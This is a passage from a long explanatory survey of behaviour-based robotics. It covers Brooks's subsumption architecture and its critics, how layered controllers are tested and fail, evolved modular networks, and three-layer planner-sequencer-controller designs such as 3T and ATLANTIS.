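| Similar situations | 27 | 65 |
| Clusters | 35 | 72 |

Three behaviours at least doubled the amount of pushing, though even in the best result pushing took up under 4 per cent of the run. Mahadevan and Connell blame this partly on the sonars, which detect boxes poorly. Judged separately, the learned behaviours did almost as well as hand-written ones and sometimes better. Random movements also worked well for getting unstuck, because thrashing about soon frees a robot.

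The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of layering. The single behaviour received no points for approaching a box, while the finding behaviour did, so some of the advantage must come from more frequent rewards. Mahadevan and Connell reasonably count this as a benefit of dividing the job, but a designer could also have given the single behaviour more detailed rewards. They concede that other ways of dividing a controller might work as well. People also chose how to divide the job, which behaviours took priority and when each could act, and these choices are much of what makes a subsumption controller hard to write.

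*An Architecture for Behavior-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Konidaris and Hayes, 2005) later joined the two lines of research. While foraging for pucks, its robot built a map of places and then learned over the map. A map with a few dozen places gives a learner far fewer situations to handle than raw sensor bits do.

### What Brooks denied

Brooks did not reject all representations, though most people remember him as saying that robots need none, a view that Toto seems to contradict. The title of his best-known essay, *Intelligence Without Representation*, encouraged this reading. A 2020 history of the debate, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his complaint that criticism on this point was invalid. He had rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed "representations which are partial models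 of the world".

Brooks argued against a central store that holds everything the robot has recorded about objects, categories and intentions, in a form that does not depend on how the robot acquired it. Such a store contains one counterpart for each object in the world. Brooks objected that a useful description depends on the task. In a classic planning problem, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program receives a description of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. In 1991 Brooks added that complete models of the surroundings are impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

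Toto's map passes most of these tests. It has no central store. Its entries record that certain detectors responded while the robot moved in a certain way, so another robot with different sensors could not use them. Brooks therefore calls Toto "much more than reactive" but denies that the features on its map are objective things in the world.

Toto's map is still a representation in the ordinary sense. The behaviour for a distant corridor stands for a place the robot can't sense, and other parts of the controller use it to choose a direction. The map can also go out of date, which is the fault Brooks found in stored models. If someone closes the corridor, the map stays wrong until Toto fails to get through. Matarić herself used the word "representation" in the title of her article.

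The ban on explicit goals is harder to defend. Once a person has pressed the button for a place, one of Toto's behaviours becomes the source of activation, and the robot's movements depend on which one it is. Toto therefore has a goal, even if that goal takes the form of a state of the network instead of a statement in logic.

### Kirsh's list

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) grants that robots without concepts could do a great deal, and that "a startling amount" of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, provided that a creature's senses respond to the right features. But he denies that nearly everything people do works this way.

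His argument turns on whether the situation determines the action. When a person walks along a corridor, what the person sees at each moment is enough to choose the next step. Kirsh listed activities for which it is not enough:

- dealing with other agents, whose actions one has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a future danger
- taking an outside view of a situation, as when following a new recipe or taking advice
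- solving problems, such as working out how much paper will wrap a parcel
- creative activities, such as much of conversation and music, which nothing in the surroundings triggers

He then argued that concepts are necessary for some kinds of perception, learning and control, or at least make them much easier. A creature with a concept can recognise the same thing in very different circumstances and combine that with other things it has learned. OBELIX, for example, kept separate estimates for its finding and pushing behaviours, so what it learned about boxes in one was not available in the other. With a concept of a box, it could have used each lesson in both.

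Kirsh finished his paper in January 1988, before Toto existed, and Toto weakens one item on the list. Toto responds to places its sensors cannot reach without using logical statements or a central planner. But it does this by storing something that stands for those places, which supports Kirsh's general point. The philosopher Andy Clark later called such tasks "representation-hungry". He expected more inner models as tasks came to involve things that are distant, abstract or nonexistent.

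Brooks answered early critics who listed things his robots couldn't do by saying that nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to dismiss an elephant because it doesn't play chess. This is a reason to work on simple abilities first. Brooks also claimed that the same methods would eventually produce the difficult ones, which this argument does not show.

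He replied at more length in *From Earwigs to Humans* (1997). He conceded that behaviour-based robots had mostly imitated how insects move and navigate, and had done very little with objects. His remedy was a robot with a human shape. The MIT group was building one called Cog, with a head, arms and a torso, and he expected it to develop its abilities through its body and contact with people, somewhat as infants do. This was more a research plan than an answer to the argument. Cog learned to reach towards things it saw, but following a recipe or taking advice was still far beyond it.

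### Does intelligence need a body?

Cog followed from what Brooks called the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. This requires connecting the system to its surroundings through sensors and motors rather than typed input and output. Brooks contrasted this with traditional AI's symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on symbols, whatever machinery supplies them. He described both as claims to be settled by evidence.

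Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, agreed that researchers should build complete agents and test them in real surroundings. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), he argued that a computer's operating system is also a real environment, so the surroundings need not be physical. Files appear and disappear, other users change things without warning, and the agent never has complete information. His group was building a "softbot", a program that carried out instructions by issuing commands to the Unix operating system.

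Etzioni's practical argument was that software experiments are inexpensive and require no hardware repairs. A researcher could study planning with incomplete information without first solving the problem of sonar echoes. Brooks would have answered that this leaves out the hard part, since he thought an abstract description supplied by a programmer hides the difficulties that perception has to overcome. Etzioni could accept this for robots but deny that it holds for intelligence in general, because a program that reads a file list receives the list itself rather than noisy sensor data about it.

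### Reasoning came first

Brooks based his hypothesis partly on the timetable of evolution. In his 1990 essay, he dates the first single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago and insects to 450 million years ago, so 87 per cent of the history of life had passed before insects appeared. He dates humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million years ago, and writing to less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks concluded that problem-solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" for a creature that can already move around in a changing world and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce.

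The time an ability took to evolve is a poor measure of its difficulty. For most of those three billion years, living things were single cells, and evolution changed their chemistry more than their ability to get round obstacles. Evolution also has no goal of producing reason, so reason may have appeared late only because few animals had much use for it.

Brooks also considered the opposite reading, that symbols might have been the key invention, since progress was rapid once they existed, and that AI researchers could therefore skip the earlier stages. He rejected this because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own. That was fair evidence about mobile robots in 1990, but weak evidence about reasoning in machines that don't have to move.

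By late 2026 the skipped stages look much less necessary. Models trained largely on text have proved famous open conjectures without first learning to move around a room. Many also work as agents that issue commands to computers, which is close to what Etzioni proposed. If Brooks was predicting the order in which machines would acquire these abilities, or advising where to begin, he was wrong.

Strictly, Brooks said that reason is simple once a machine can move and react as animals do, and this narrower claim remains untested because no one has built such a machine. His defenders can also point out that people with bodies wrote the text used to train language models, so the models may have inherited some grounding from them. But this defence concedes much of Brooks's position, because he had excluded typed input altogether. Training on an enormous written record is not obviously "simple"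 either.

The other half of his claim was that sensing and moving are the harder problem, and here he has a stronger case.

### Brooks on learned robots

Brooks has long been sceptical of machine learning. In 2017 he called it a bandwagon and complained that its methods could do hardly any of what human learning can. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) applies this criticism to companies that train human-shaped robots on videos of people using their hands.

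He argues that the videos leave out the most important data, which is touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, and people rely on them constantly. In an experiment he cites, a woman lights a match easily, but with numbed fingertips she fumbles and takes far longer, although she can see just as well. A camera records how the fingers move but almost nothing about the forces between them and the match.

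He also disputes the usual analogy with speech and images, where learning from huge amounts of raw data succeeded. He says engineers in those fields had spent decades finding good ways to capture and compress the signals, and the learning systems were built on that work. Touch has no comparable tradition. This applies the 1990 argument about grounding to learned models instead of logical ones.

In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots controlled by a model trained partly on its own practice had made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for a factory. It was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch comparable to a hand's. These results show that a robot can do a fair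 amount of useful handling by sight, and that practice on a real robot supplies some of what videos leave out.

Other developers have come closer to Brooks's view. In October 2025, Figure introduced a humanoid robot with fingertip sensors that the company said could detect a force of three grams.

These results don't contradict his main claim, which is about matching the dexterity of a human hand. Coffee cups and cardboard boxes are in view of the cameras. A better test would be finding a key in a pocket or starting a nut on a bolt behind a panel, because the hand has to work out of the cameras' view.

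In 2018 Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. In his scorecard of 1 January 2026, he added that deployed robots would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He has a commercial stake in the question, since he co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots rather than humanoid ones.

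## Testing a layered controller and finding where it fails

Toto and Genghis each gained abilities as their builders added to a controller that already worked. Any addition can also introduce a fault. The builder then has to find out whether the fault lies in the old layers, the new one, or the way they interact.

### Locating a fault

Each layer of a subsumption controller can run without the layers above it, so a builder can narrow the search in three steps:

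1. Switch off the new layer and repeat the test. If the robot still misbehaves, the fault is in the old layers or the hardware.
2. If the robot now behaves, disconnect the new layer's wires to the old ones and feed it recorded sensor readings. If it sends the wrong messages, the fault is in the new layer.
3. If the messages are right, reconnect the wires one at a time. The fault should return with the wire that causes it.

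The first step can mislead, because a new layer takes the robot to new places. With only level 0, Allen stood in a large empty space. If level 0 handled narrow gaps badly, nobody would notice until level 1 made the robot wander into one. Switching off level 1 would hide the fault without fixing it, so the builder also has to put the robot back by hand where it failed.

The third step would catch the fault that made the robot move back and forth in front of a wall, which was a suppression that lasted 1.5 seconds instead of 20. It would not catch Genghis sagging on steep slopes, because there the legs affected each other through the body and the ground, not through any wire.

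### What watching reveals

People often asked Brooks whether such controllers were almost impossible to debug. He answered in 1990 that debugging had not been a great source of frustration. He thought it was easy because anyone watching the robot can immediately see how it interacts with the world, with no layers of abstraction in between. He did not credit his tools or any natural superiority of the architecture.

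This is fair when the symptom points to the cause. Bryson saw her simulated animal freeze in front of cats, and she could correct that directly. But an observer sees only what the robot does and has to guess which reading or message caused it. Brooks himself gives an example in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*. The compass on one of Connell's robots showed north in different directions in different parts of the building. The readings were consistent at any one place, but nobody could predict them without taking a similar sensor to that exact spot. If such a robot turns the wrong way in one corridor, the mistake looks the same whether the compass or the program is at fault.

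The same article contains a possible remedy, although Brooks intended it for proofs about a controller. He describes a behaviour by the sensor readings it should produce. When a robot approaches a charging socket, for instance, the socket should appear in every camera frame and never get smaller from one frame to the next. A builder can check a recording against this description and find the first frame where the approach went wrong.

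Watching also works best for the person who built the robot and remembers why each part is there. The 2020 history *Intelligence without Representation* quotes one roboticist explaining that no plans existed for research robots that people had built experimentally, "patch upon patch upon kludge".

### A controller that flew an aircraft

In 1991 Hartley and Pipitone reported on a subsumption controller they had written to fly a simulated aircraft from take-off to landing. The controller worked, but they had several complaints, which Gat quotes at length. The main one was that subsumption is "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a designer cannot write the upper layers independently, and they become increasingly complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

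Brooks's rule against altering finished layers is meant to prevent this, and it worked well on Genghis. But it only helps if the builder got the lower layers right the first time, and Brooks revised Allen's level 0. If someone fits a more powerful engine to an aircraft, for example, the lowest layer has to change, and every message that a higher layer reads from it or replaces may have a different effect.

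An aircraft's controller is also awkward to build in layers. Allen could stand still under level 0 while Brooks tested it, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely do nothing, so its lowest layer has to control speed, height and balance together.

This project also led Hartley to object to letting behaviours communicate through the world, because very similar states can call for different responses. An aircraft that is low, slow and descending should carry on if it is on the final approach to a runway, but it needs more power at once if it has just taken off. A module could store the phase of the flight, since subsumption modules have states, but every behaviour that depends on the phase would then need a wire from that module. Herbert's behaviours managed without such wires, but these could not, because here the world does not supply the missing information.

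Their last complaint was that they sometimes found it "completely artificial" to call one behaviour more high-level than another, and that in some situations the lower one should take priority. For example, a low layer might push the nose down to keep the wings from stalling while a higher layer pulls it up to reach a chosen altitude. If the higher layer suppresses the lower one, the aircraft stalls. A designer can avoid this by leaving some low-level routes alone, as Brooks did with the halt messages in Allen, but must then remember each exception when adding the next layer.

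Gat concludes from these findings that subsumption's only mechanism for combining behaviours often doesn't work. One project in a simulator is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as the quoted findings include no comparison with another controller for the same aircraft. But the complaints are specific, and the first matches what happened to Brooks's own code.

A smaller study raised similar concerns. Arnold (1989), in *Experiences with the subsumption architecture*, describes a simulator for building and testing subsumption controllers quickly. While building it and writing only two sample layers, Arnold ran into questions about duplicated code, how to divide up the problem, how far each layer commits the designer, and how complex a large system would become. Arnold does not present these as measured defects, but they are points for a project team to consider before choosing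 the architecture.

### Hannibal and its failing sensors

A vehicle can also change while it is running, because sensors drift and motors break. *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*, Ferrell's master's thesis under Brooks, deals with this problem on a six-legged robot called Hannibal. MIT built Hannibal to study how small rovers might explore Mars or the Moon, where nobody can repair them. It weighed about 6 pounds (2.7 kilograms) and had more than 100 sensors, 19 joints and 8 computers. Its controller ran about 1,500 simple processes at the same time.

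Ferrell arranged the processes in three levels. The lowest drove the motors, sensed the terrain and handled hardware faults. The middle level controlled walking on flat ground and adjusted the gait if a leg failed. The top level dealt with obstacles, holes and slopes.

The fault handling began with monitoring processes that checked each sensor against what the leg was doing at that moment, since a foot sensor should not report contact with the ground while the leg is swinging through the air. Other processes checked whether the monitors agreed. Behaviours that used ground contact information read it from a "virtual sensor" instead of directly from the foot sensor. The virtual sensor drew on several physical sensors and could mask the failure of one. Further processes recalibrated sensors that had drifted and brought repaired parts back into use.

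Ferrell wrote, debugged and tested all of Hannibal's code on the robot itself, without simulation. She concluded from her experiments that Hannibal walked over varied terrain in real time and tolerated many kinds of hardware failure. At the time, she knew of no other autonomous robot that could tolerate failed sensors or motors.

Hannibal is the best evidence that a subsumption controller can have a very large number of parts and still work. Its 1,500 processes form more than 1.1 million pairs that could in principle interfere with each other, which is too many for anyone to check. The 57 modules of Genghis form only about 1,600. Ferrell kept the number manageable by dividing the control evenly among the legs, which communicated through the body and the ground, so much of the controller is presumably the same design repeated six times, as on Genghis.

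The result only partly answers Hartley and Pipitone, whose complaint was about changes that the designer had not planned for. Hannibal could lose a foot sensor without a redesign because Ferrell had expected foot sensors to fail and had written processes for that case.

### Whether the designer divides the job well

Hartley, Pipitone and Ferrell all chose the behaviours themselves. Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, tested whether people are good at making this choice. His robot was a Khepera, a round machine 55 millimetres across with two wheels and a gripper. It had to pick up five small cylinders in a walled arena of 60 by 35 centimetres and drop them over the wall. The cylinders and the walls were both white, so the robot's infrared sensors could tell them apart only from certain positions.

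A neural network, made up of simple units with adjustable connections, controlled the robot. Nolfi compared five designs:

- a network with direct connections from sensors to motors
- a network with four extra units in between
- a network with a simple memory, which fed two of its outputs back in as inputs
- a network that Nolfi had divided into two modules, one for when the gripper was empty and one for when it was full
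- a network with two modules for each of the four outputs (left wheel, right wheel, picking up and releasing), which competed for control of that output at every step

The networks evolved in a simulator. Each run began with 100 random networks. The program scored them mainly on how many cylinders they removed, made five randomly changed copies of each of the best 20, and repeated this for 1,000 generations. Nolfi did ten runs for each design, then loaded the best network from each run into the real robot. The robot passed if it cleared the arena within 5,000 steps without any mistakes, such as hitting a wall or trying to pick one up.

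Seven of the ten networks with competing modules passed, compared with one or two for each of the other designs, including the one Nolfi had divided himself. All the designs except the simplest were performing at a high level in the simulator by the end, so most of the difference appeared on the real robot.

The successful networks divided the job differently from the way a person would. Nolfi examined one that used a single module for three of the outputs and switched between two modules only for the right wheel. Both of the right wheel's modules were active in every phase of the job, including searching, approaching, carrying and avoiding. Which one controlled the wheel depended mostly on whether an object was close and roughly in front of the robot.

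Nolfi explains this by distinguishing two descriptions of behaviour. The distal description is what an observer sees, such as "approach the cylinder". The proximal description is how the robot responds to each pattern of sensor readings. The two divide the job differently. With its gripper full, the robot should avoid cylinders and approach walls, and with its gripper empty it should do the reverse. An observer would call these separate behaviours. But from most positions the sensors can't distinguish a cylinder from a wall, so the right movement is the same in both cases, and two separate modules would each have to learn it. If the job is divided into approaching and avoiding, the robot also has to identify the object before it can choose a module, and identifying the object is the hardest part of the task.

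This result seriously challenges the method of listing abilities and building a layer for each, but the experiment has limits. None of the five designs was a subsumption controller, and Nolfi tried only one division by hand. The competing modules also had about twice as many adjustable connections as the hand-divided network. If the designs were equally good, a gap as large as seven to two, with ten runs per design, would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, though the poor performance of all four alternatives strengthens Nolfi's case.

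The process also still needed a designer. At first the networks never learned to avoid other cylinders while carrying one, because the situation rarely came up. Nolfi solved this by placing a new cylinder in front of the robot each time it picked one up.

The better controllers were also harder to understand. Nolfi concedes that it is difficult to work out how a network operates when it uses many competing modules. If a robot with a hand-built controller grasps a wall, its builder knows which module to inspect first, but the evolved network has no module dedicated to that behaviour.

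### How many layers

In 1987 Brooks reported that his group had run three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. Two years later Genghis had eight, if each added ability counts as a layer, but all of them concerned walking. Hannibal had three levels with 1,500 processes. The number of layers is therefore a poor measure of complexity, and the number of parts is a poor guide to how many different jobs a robot can do.

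In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks writes that nobody knew how well behaviour-based schemes would scale, and that nobody had tools for predicting the conflicts and other unexpected interactions that might arise when behaviours were combined. He considered these two problems central to the field. Until someone solved the second, a builder could find conflicts only by running the robot.

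### Tsotsos's argument from complexity

The computer scientist John Tsotsos argued that purely reactive designs face a mathematical limit. He began with a basic visual task, deciding whether one image appears inside another. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* (2017), which looks back on this work, gives the example of finding a hexagon in a sky full of stars. If the search can't use any information about the target, any subset of the stars could be the right one. Ten stars have 1,024 subsets, and each additional star doubles the number.

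Tsotsos (1989), in *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*, proved that this unguided search is NP-complete, which means that every known general method for it can take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. When knowledge of the target guides the search, the time grows only in proportion to the number of items in view. He called the result the strongest possible evidence for abandoning purely bottom-up vision as a general method.

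A simple count of the worst case is

*P*² × 2^*P* × 2^*M*,

where *P* is the number of points in the image and *M* is the number of features, such as colour, that each point may have. The first term is the cost of comparing the images, the second is the number of subsets of points, and the third is the number of subsets of features.

Herbert's laser produced an image of 256 by 32 points every second. With *P* = 8,192, the second term alone is a number with 2,467 digits. Yet Herbert found shapes like soda cans in these images as they arrived, using four small processors that could each spend only about 30 instructions on a point. It could do this because Connell had built the can finder to look for one kind of shape. The exponential result does not apply to Herbert because the program contained knowledge of the target from the start.

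Tsotsos later extended the argument from vision to the choice of behaviour. *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* lists "unbounded stimulus-behavior search", in which nothing limits which part of the sensory input should trigger which behaviour, among the problems that are probably intractable. A subsumption designer sets those limits in advance by choosing a trigger for each behaviour. Ten behaviours with fixed triggers need ten searches of the image, and each can run on its own processor.

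The argument is stronger when the target keeps changing. Suppose people ask a household robot for a red mug, then a set of keys, then a blue book. If 20 yes-or-no features describe an object, there are more than a million possible descriptions, and the designer can't build a detector for each. One part of the controller has to send the vision system a description of the target. *Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) stresses this use of task knowledge to guide perception. Subsumption wires could carry that description, but Herbert had no wires between its behaviours.

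Other researchers disputed the proof, including Kube (1991) in a commentary titled *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*. The way Tsotsos had set up the problem allows methods that avoid exponential time, though they may not give exact or optimal answers. Tsotsos replied that these methods rely on steps with no counterpart in the brain and take times that do not match human performance. That may be a good answer about human vision, but it does little to limit robots, which can use any method that runs fast enough.

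Complexity is also a problem for classical planning, which, as Brooks points out, researchers had proved intractable even in quite limited circumstances. Planning and subsumption robots can both work only by giving up full generality. Ye and Tsotsos (1999), in *Knowledge Granularity Spectrum, Action Pyramid, and the Scaling Problem*, accordingly say that a robot scales to a particular task if it can produce, in time, the range of behaviours that task requires. By that standard, Herbert's vision scaled to finding cans, but whether subsumption scales to housework is a separate question.

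### Brooks's replies to his critics

Brooks had two general answers to people who doubted that his robots would cope with more. The first concerned unusual cases. Audiences liked to tell him that the robot would do the wrong thing if they changed its surroundings in some particular way. He called this habit "puzzlitis". He wrote that AI researchers try to show that a program is general by choosing the most obscure case and showing that the program can handle it. Such cases seldom occur in practice, but handling them makes a robot more complicated and less robust overall. He wanted builders to work on the puzzles that arise naturally where the robot operates.

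This is sensible advice for a robot that collects cans, since little is lost if Herbert fails to recognise a can lying upside down in a flowerpot. The advice is riskier when a rare case can do serious harm. An aircraft may stall close to the ground on very few flights, but its controller still has to handle it. Hartley and Pipitone's difficulties involved routine situations anyway, since every flight includes a take-off and a landing.

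His second answer was that his side should be free to work towards its goal in stages, as supporters of symbolic AI had been. He admitted that both sides were hoping their methods would carry over to harder problems. Traditional programs did sophisticated reasoning, but only in very simple worlds, and had yet to work in complicated ones. His robots already worked in noisy, complicated worlds but did only simple things there.

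The request was reasonable in 1990, but it also let critics judge the approach later by whether the next stages had arrived. Gat thought in 1998 that they had not. He wrote that no subsumption robot since Herbert had matched its abilities, although Herbert was unreliable. He suggested that the architecture had reached a "capability ceiling", possibly because it offers no means of managing complexity. Hannibal was a more advanced walker than any earlier robot from the same laboratory, so the ceiling varied by task. It was lowest for jobs with many different steps. By 1991 at least three groups, one led by Herbert's programmer, had responded by putting a planner above the reactions.

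## Adding a planner above the reactions

The higher layers of Tooth, the cup-collecting robot of 1989, supplied input to the lower ones instead of overriding them. A year later the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California used the same method on an outdoor rover, Rocky III. Both robots were dependable, but each could do only one job. The planners of the early 1990s were largely an attempt to remove that limit.

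### Advice in place of overriding

Tooth had two 8-bit processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each, and Rocky III's program took up about 10 kilobytes. According to Ivlev, Gat and colleagues (1994), JPL wanted such small controllers because planetary rovers need some autonomy, but a small rover can power only a small computer. The rovers need autonomy because radio signals take too long to reach another planet for a person on Earth to steer them.

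According to *Rocky*, the KISS Institute for Practical Robotics' history of the JPL prototypes, Rocky III drove dozens of metres, looked for soft soil, scooped some up, found its way back to a mock landing craft and put the soil in a box. It could detect whether it had picked up rock or sand.

On Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layer might, for example, supply a preferred heading, which the avoidance routine follows while the way is clear and ignores when an obstacle is close. Allen's Avoid module treated the headings from Wander similarly, but it also suppressed Runaway. If the upper layer only supplies inputs, a designer can write it without studying how the lower layer works inside. Hartley and Pipitone's difficulty with their aircraft was that they had to study this.

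Gat, who worked on both robots, reports that they ran many dozens of trials without failing. That is a much better record than Herbert's, but the robots could still fail occasionally. If "many dozens" means 60 trials, a robot that fails one time in twenty would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without failing. JPL (1991) reported that in a desert test in September 1991, Rocky III crossed boulder-strewn ground much like a Viking landing site on Mars, but the engineers were mainly checking the wheels and suspension, so the test adds little evidence about the control program.

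Neither robot was "taskable", as Gat puts it. A programmer had to rewrite the control program to make Tooth collect something else or take the cups somewhere else.

### What each layer may store

The three groups that worked on this problem around 1991 arrived at designs with the same three parts, all running at the same time. A controller runs the fast reactions, a sequencer chooses which reactions to run and when to change them, and a deliberator does slow work such as planning. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, describe a "surprising consensus" forming around this design among AI researchers who worked on robots.

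Gat thinks there are three parts because there are three ways to treat stored information. The controller stores as little as possible, the sequencer stores memories, and the deliberator stores predictions. Each kind of information can mislead the robot in a different way. A sonar reading that the robot uses immediately has hardly any time to go out of date. A record that the robot has searched the kitchen for keys stays true, but somebody may have left them there since. A plan that relies on a door being open in five minutes may already be wrong.

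The controller may still keep a few readings to smooth out noise, and it may keep other information for a short, fixed time, so that a mistake cannot last. When a missed sonar echo makes a wall seem to vanish, a wall-following robot without any memory turns towards the wall and hits it. To prevent this, Gat's robot Alfred, a cylinder 30 centimetres across with twelve sonars, rejected any reading much longer than the last good one and turned to the heading it had at the time of that good reading. If it travelled two metres without another good reading, it stopped.

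In 1993 Alfred entered a contest in which a robot had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had an accurate map but no information about its starting point. Its controller found a wall and followed it. The sequencer recorded the left and right turns, and the deliberator compared them with the map until only one place matched, then planned a path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the pot was nearby because it couldn't detect the pot itself.

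One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days. The deliberator could use simple exhaustive searches because the lower layers handled sonar echoes and cluttered floors, leaving it only a small maze to deal with. Gat calls these searches "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI, and he regards this simplicity as the main benefit of the design.

### Routines that detect their own failures

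The sequencer can correct a failure only if something detects it. In *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, Gat (1992) therefore recommends routines that may fail but almost always detect their own failures. He takes this idea, called cognizant failure, from the researcher James Firby. Such routines are much easier to write than ones that always work.

Suppose a routine for driving through a doorway works 70 per cent of the time. If it detects every failure and the sequencer allows up to three attempts, the chance of getting through rises to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. If the routine misses one failure in ten, the figure falls to 94 per cent, and in another 4 per cent of cases the robot carries on as if it were in the next room. This is worse than a detected failure, because every later step begins in the wrong place. The calculation assumes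 that each attempt is independent, which is not true if, for example, the door is locked.

A time limit is often enough to detect a failure. Alfred came second in another event at the 1993 contest without any planning. It had to leave a furnished office by a door that could be in any of three places. The sequencer aimed the robot at one of them. If the robot's estimated position showed that it was outside, it headed for the finish. If time ran out first, it tried the next place.

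### A delivery and a shut door

In an invented example, a robot has to take a parcel to an office by three o'clock. It sets off at 2.50 and drives at half a metre per second. The shortest route goes through a fire door 30 metres away.

1. The deliberator chooses this route and passes the sequencer three tasks: go to the fire door, go through it, and go to the office.
2. The sequencer turns on the routine for following a corridor, then the one for passing through a doorway. It also turns on monitors that report when the robot has arrived or cannot go on.
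3. The door is shut. The controller stops the robot because something is close in front of it, and would do the same for a person.
4. A monitor reports that the way is blocked. The sequencer waits 20 seconds in case the obstacle moves, tries again, records that the door is shut and reports that the task has failed.
5. The deliberator leaves the door out and finds a detour of 180 metres, which takes six minutes. The robot arrives just before 2.58. If the detour took fifteen minutes, the deliberator would give up the delivery and send the robot back.

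Each layer held a different kind of information about the door. The deliberator's plan was based on the door being open, the sequencer had recorded that it was shut, and the controller had only a reading of something a short distance ahead. While the deliberator searched for a detour, the controller could still move the robot out of somebody's way.

Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, describe a robot at the MITRE research organisation that found its way from a laboratory to the elevator using its sonars and bar-coded tags on the walls. If a hallway or doorway was blocked, it planned a new route and checked that it could still meet its deadlines. If the detour was too long, it returned to report failure.

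The 3T architecture is named for its three tiers. Its controller works in cycles of milliseconds, its sequencer in tenths of a second, and its planner in seconds to tens of seconds. These rates determine where each part of a job belongs. Obstacle avoidance has to be in the controller. Path planning must stay out of the controller because it would hold up everything that depends on the result. The volume of data also matters, so camera images stay in the controller, which passes up only short signals such as "hall blocked".

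### Who commands whom

Three-layer robots differ in how much control the planner has over the other layers. In 3T, the planner is in charge. It puts tasks on the sequencer's list, monitors the results and changes the plan. In ATLANTIS, Gat's own architecture, the sequencer starts the planner when an answer is needed and can stop it before it finishes. The planner puts its results in a database, and the sequencer uses them as advice.

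Ronald Arkin's AuRA (Autonomous Robot Architecture) builds on his motor schemas, which he combined by adding vectors. In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie describe three levels of planning. A mission planner sets the overall aims, a navigator finds a route made of straight segments, and a pilot chooses and adjusts the schemas for each segment. The schemas then control the robot without a map, and planning resumes only if they can't reach the goal.

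| | 3T | ATLANTIS | AuRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the planner | It runs throughout the job | A request from the sequencer | A new mission, or a failure of the behaviours |
| What the planner supplies | Tasks for the sequencer | Advice that the sequencer can look up | A set of behaviours and their settings |
| What happens without the planner | The sequencer can run routine jobs | The robot can still do simpler jobs | A person has to set the behaviours for each environment |

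Treating a plan as advice rather than a command should reduce the harm done when the plan is late or mistaken. Gat (1993), in *On the Role of Stored Internal State*, argues that stored information can guide a robot but should not control it directly, because immediate control still needs local sensor readings. A robot running ATLANTIS keeps reacting at full speed however long the planner takes.

Gat tested ATLANTIS on Robbie, a large outdoor rover with stereo cameras. The robot had three goals and no map. It reached the first and was on its way to the second when the cameras detected new obstacles. The deliberator calculated that the third goal was now easier to reach and advised the sequencer to send the robot there first. The robot travelled about 40 metres in all, at roughly two metres a minute.

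Gat ran longer tests in a simulator, where the robot collected rocks, photographed wandering "martians" and returned to base for fuel. In one run the planner calculated that there was too little fuel to collect another rock and advised going back. An obstacle that the simulated cameras had missed then blocked the way. The robot went round it without involving the planner, whose advice still applied. Gat also swapped in a different planner without having to change any other code.

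The simulated robot covered more than 30 kilometres in just over 20 hours, including one run of eight hours. That is about 25 metres a minute, over ten times Robbie's speed. The simulator also assumed that picking up a rock always succeeds. The tests are good evidence that an ordinary planner can work with fast reactions for hours without interfering with them, but weaker evidence about how the robot would do jobs on real ground. Gat gives no success rates.

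Many of 3T's jobs did not need a planner. At the University of Chicago, a robot called Chip picked up hundreds of pieces of rubbish and ran for several hours on the controller and sequencer alone. Another robot spent 30 to 40 minutes at a time looking for people in shirts of particular colours, while its sequencer recorded where it had already looked.

The planner was more useful for a simulated space-station robot with a list of repairs at several sites. If one of the robot's attachment points on the station was broken, the sequencer chose another. Sometimes the next item was also within reach from there, so the planner removed a move from the plan. Later, two people connected the planner and sequencer to a pair of real robot arms. Within two weeks the arms were carrying out commands from the sequencer, and within a month they were replacing items under the planner's direction.

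Brooks had dismissed designs of this type in 1991 as postponing the limitations of the reasoner. He was partly right, since the planner still fails when its predictions are wrong. But it has less to predict. For example, it has to predict whether a corridor leads to the elevator, while the controller handles the people standing in it.

Hexmoor and Kortenkamp identify a harder problem, which is that nobody had a systematic way to turn the controller's readings into the symbols a planner uses. For each robot, a programmer had to decide which pattern of sonar echoes counted as a blocked hallway. Most of these architectures also ran their reactions as fast as they could, with no guarantee of meeting a deadline. Bonasso and colleagues concede that 3T could request a certain rate for a routine but could not enforce it.

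### A planner built from behaviours

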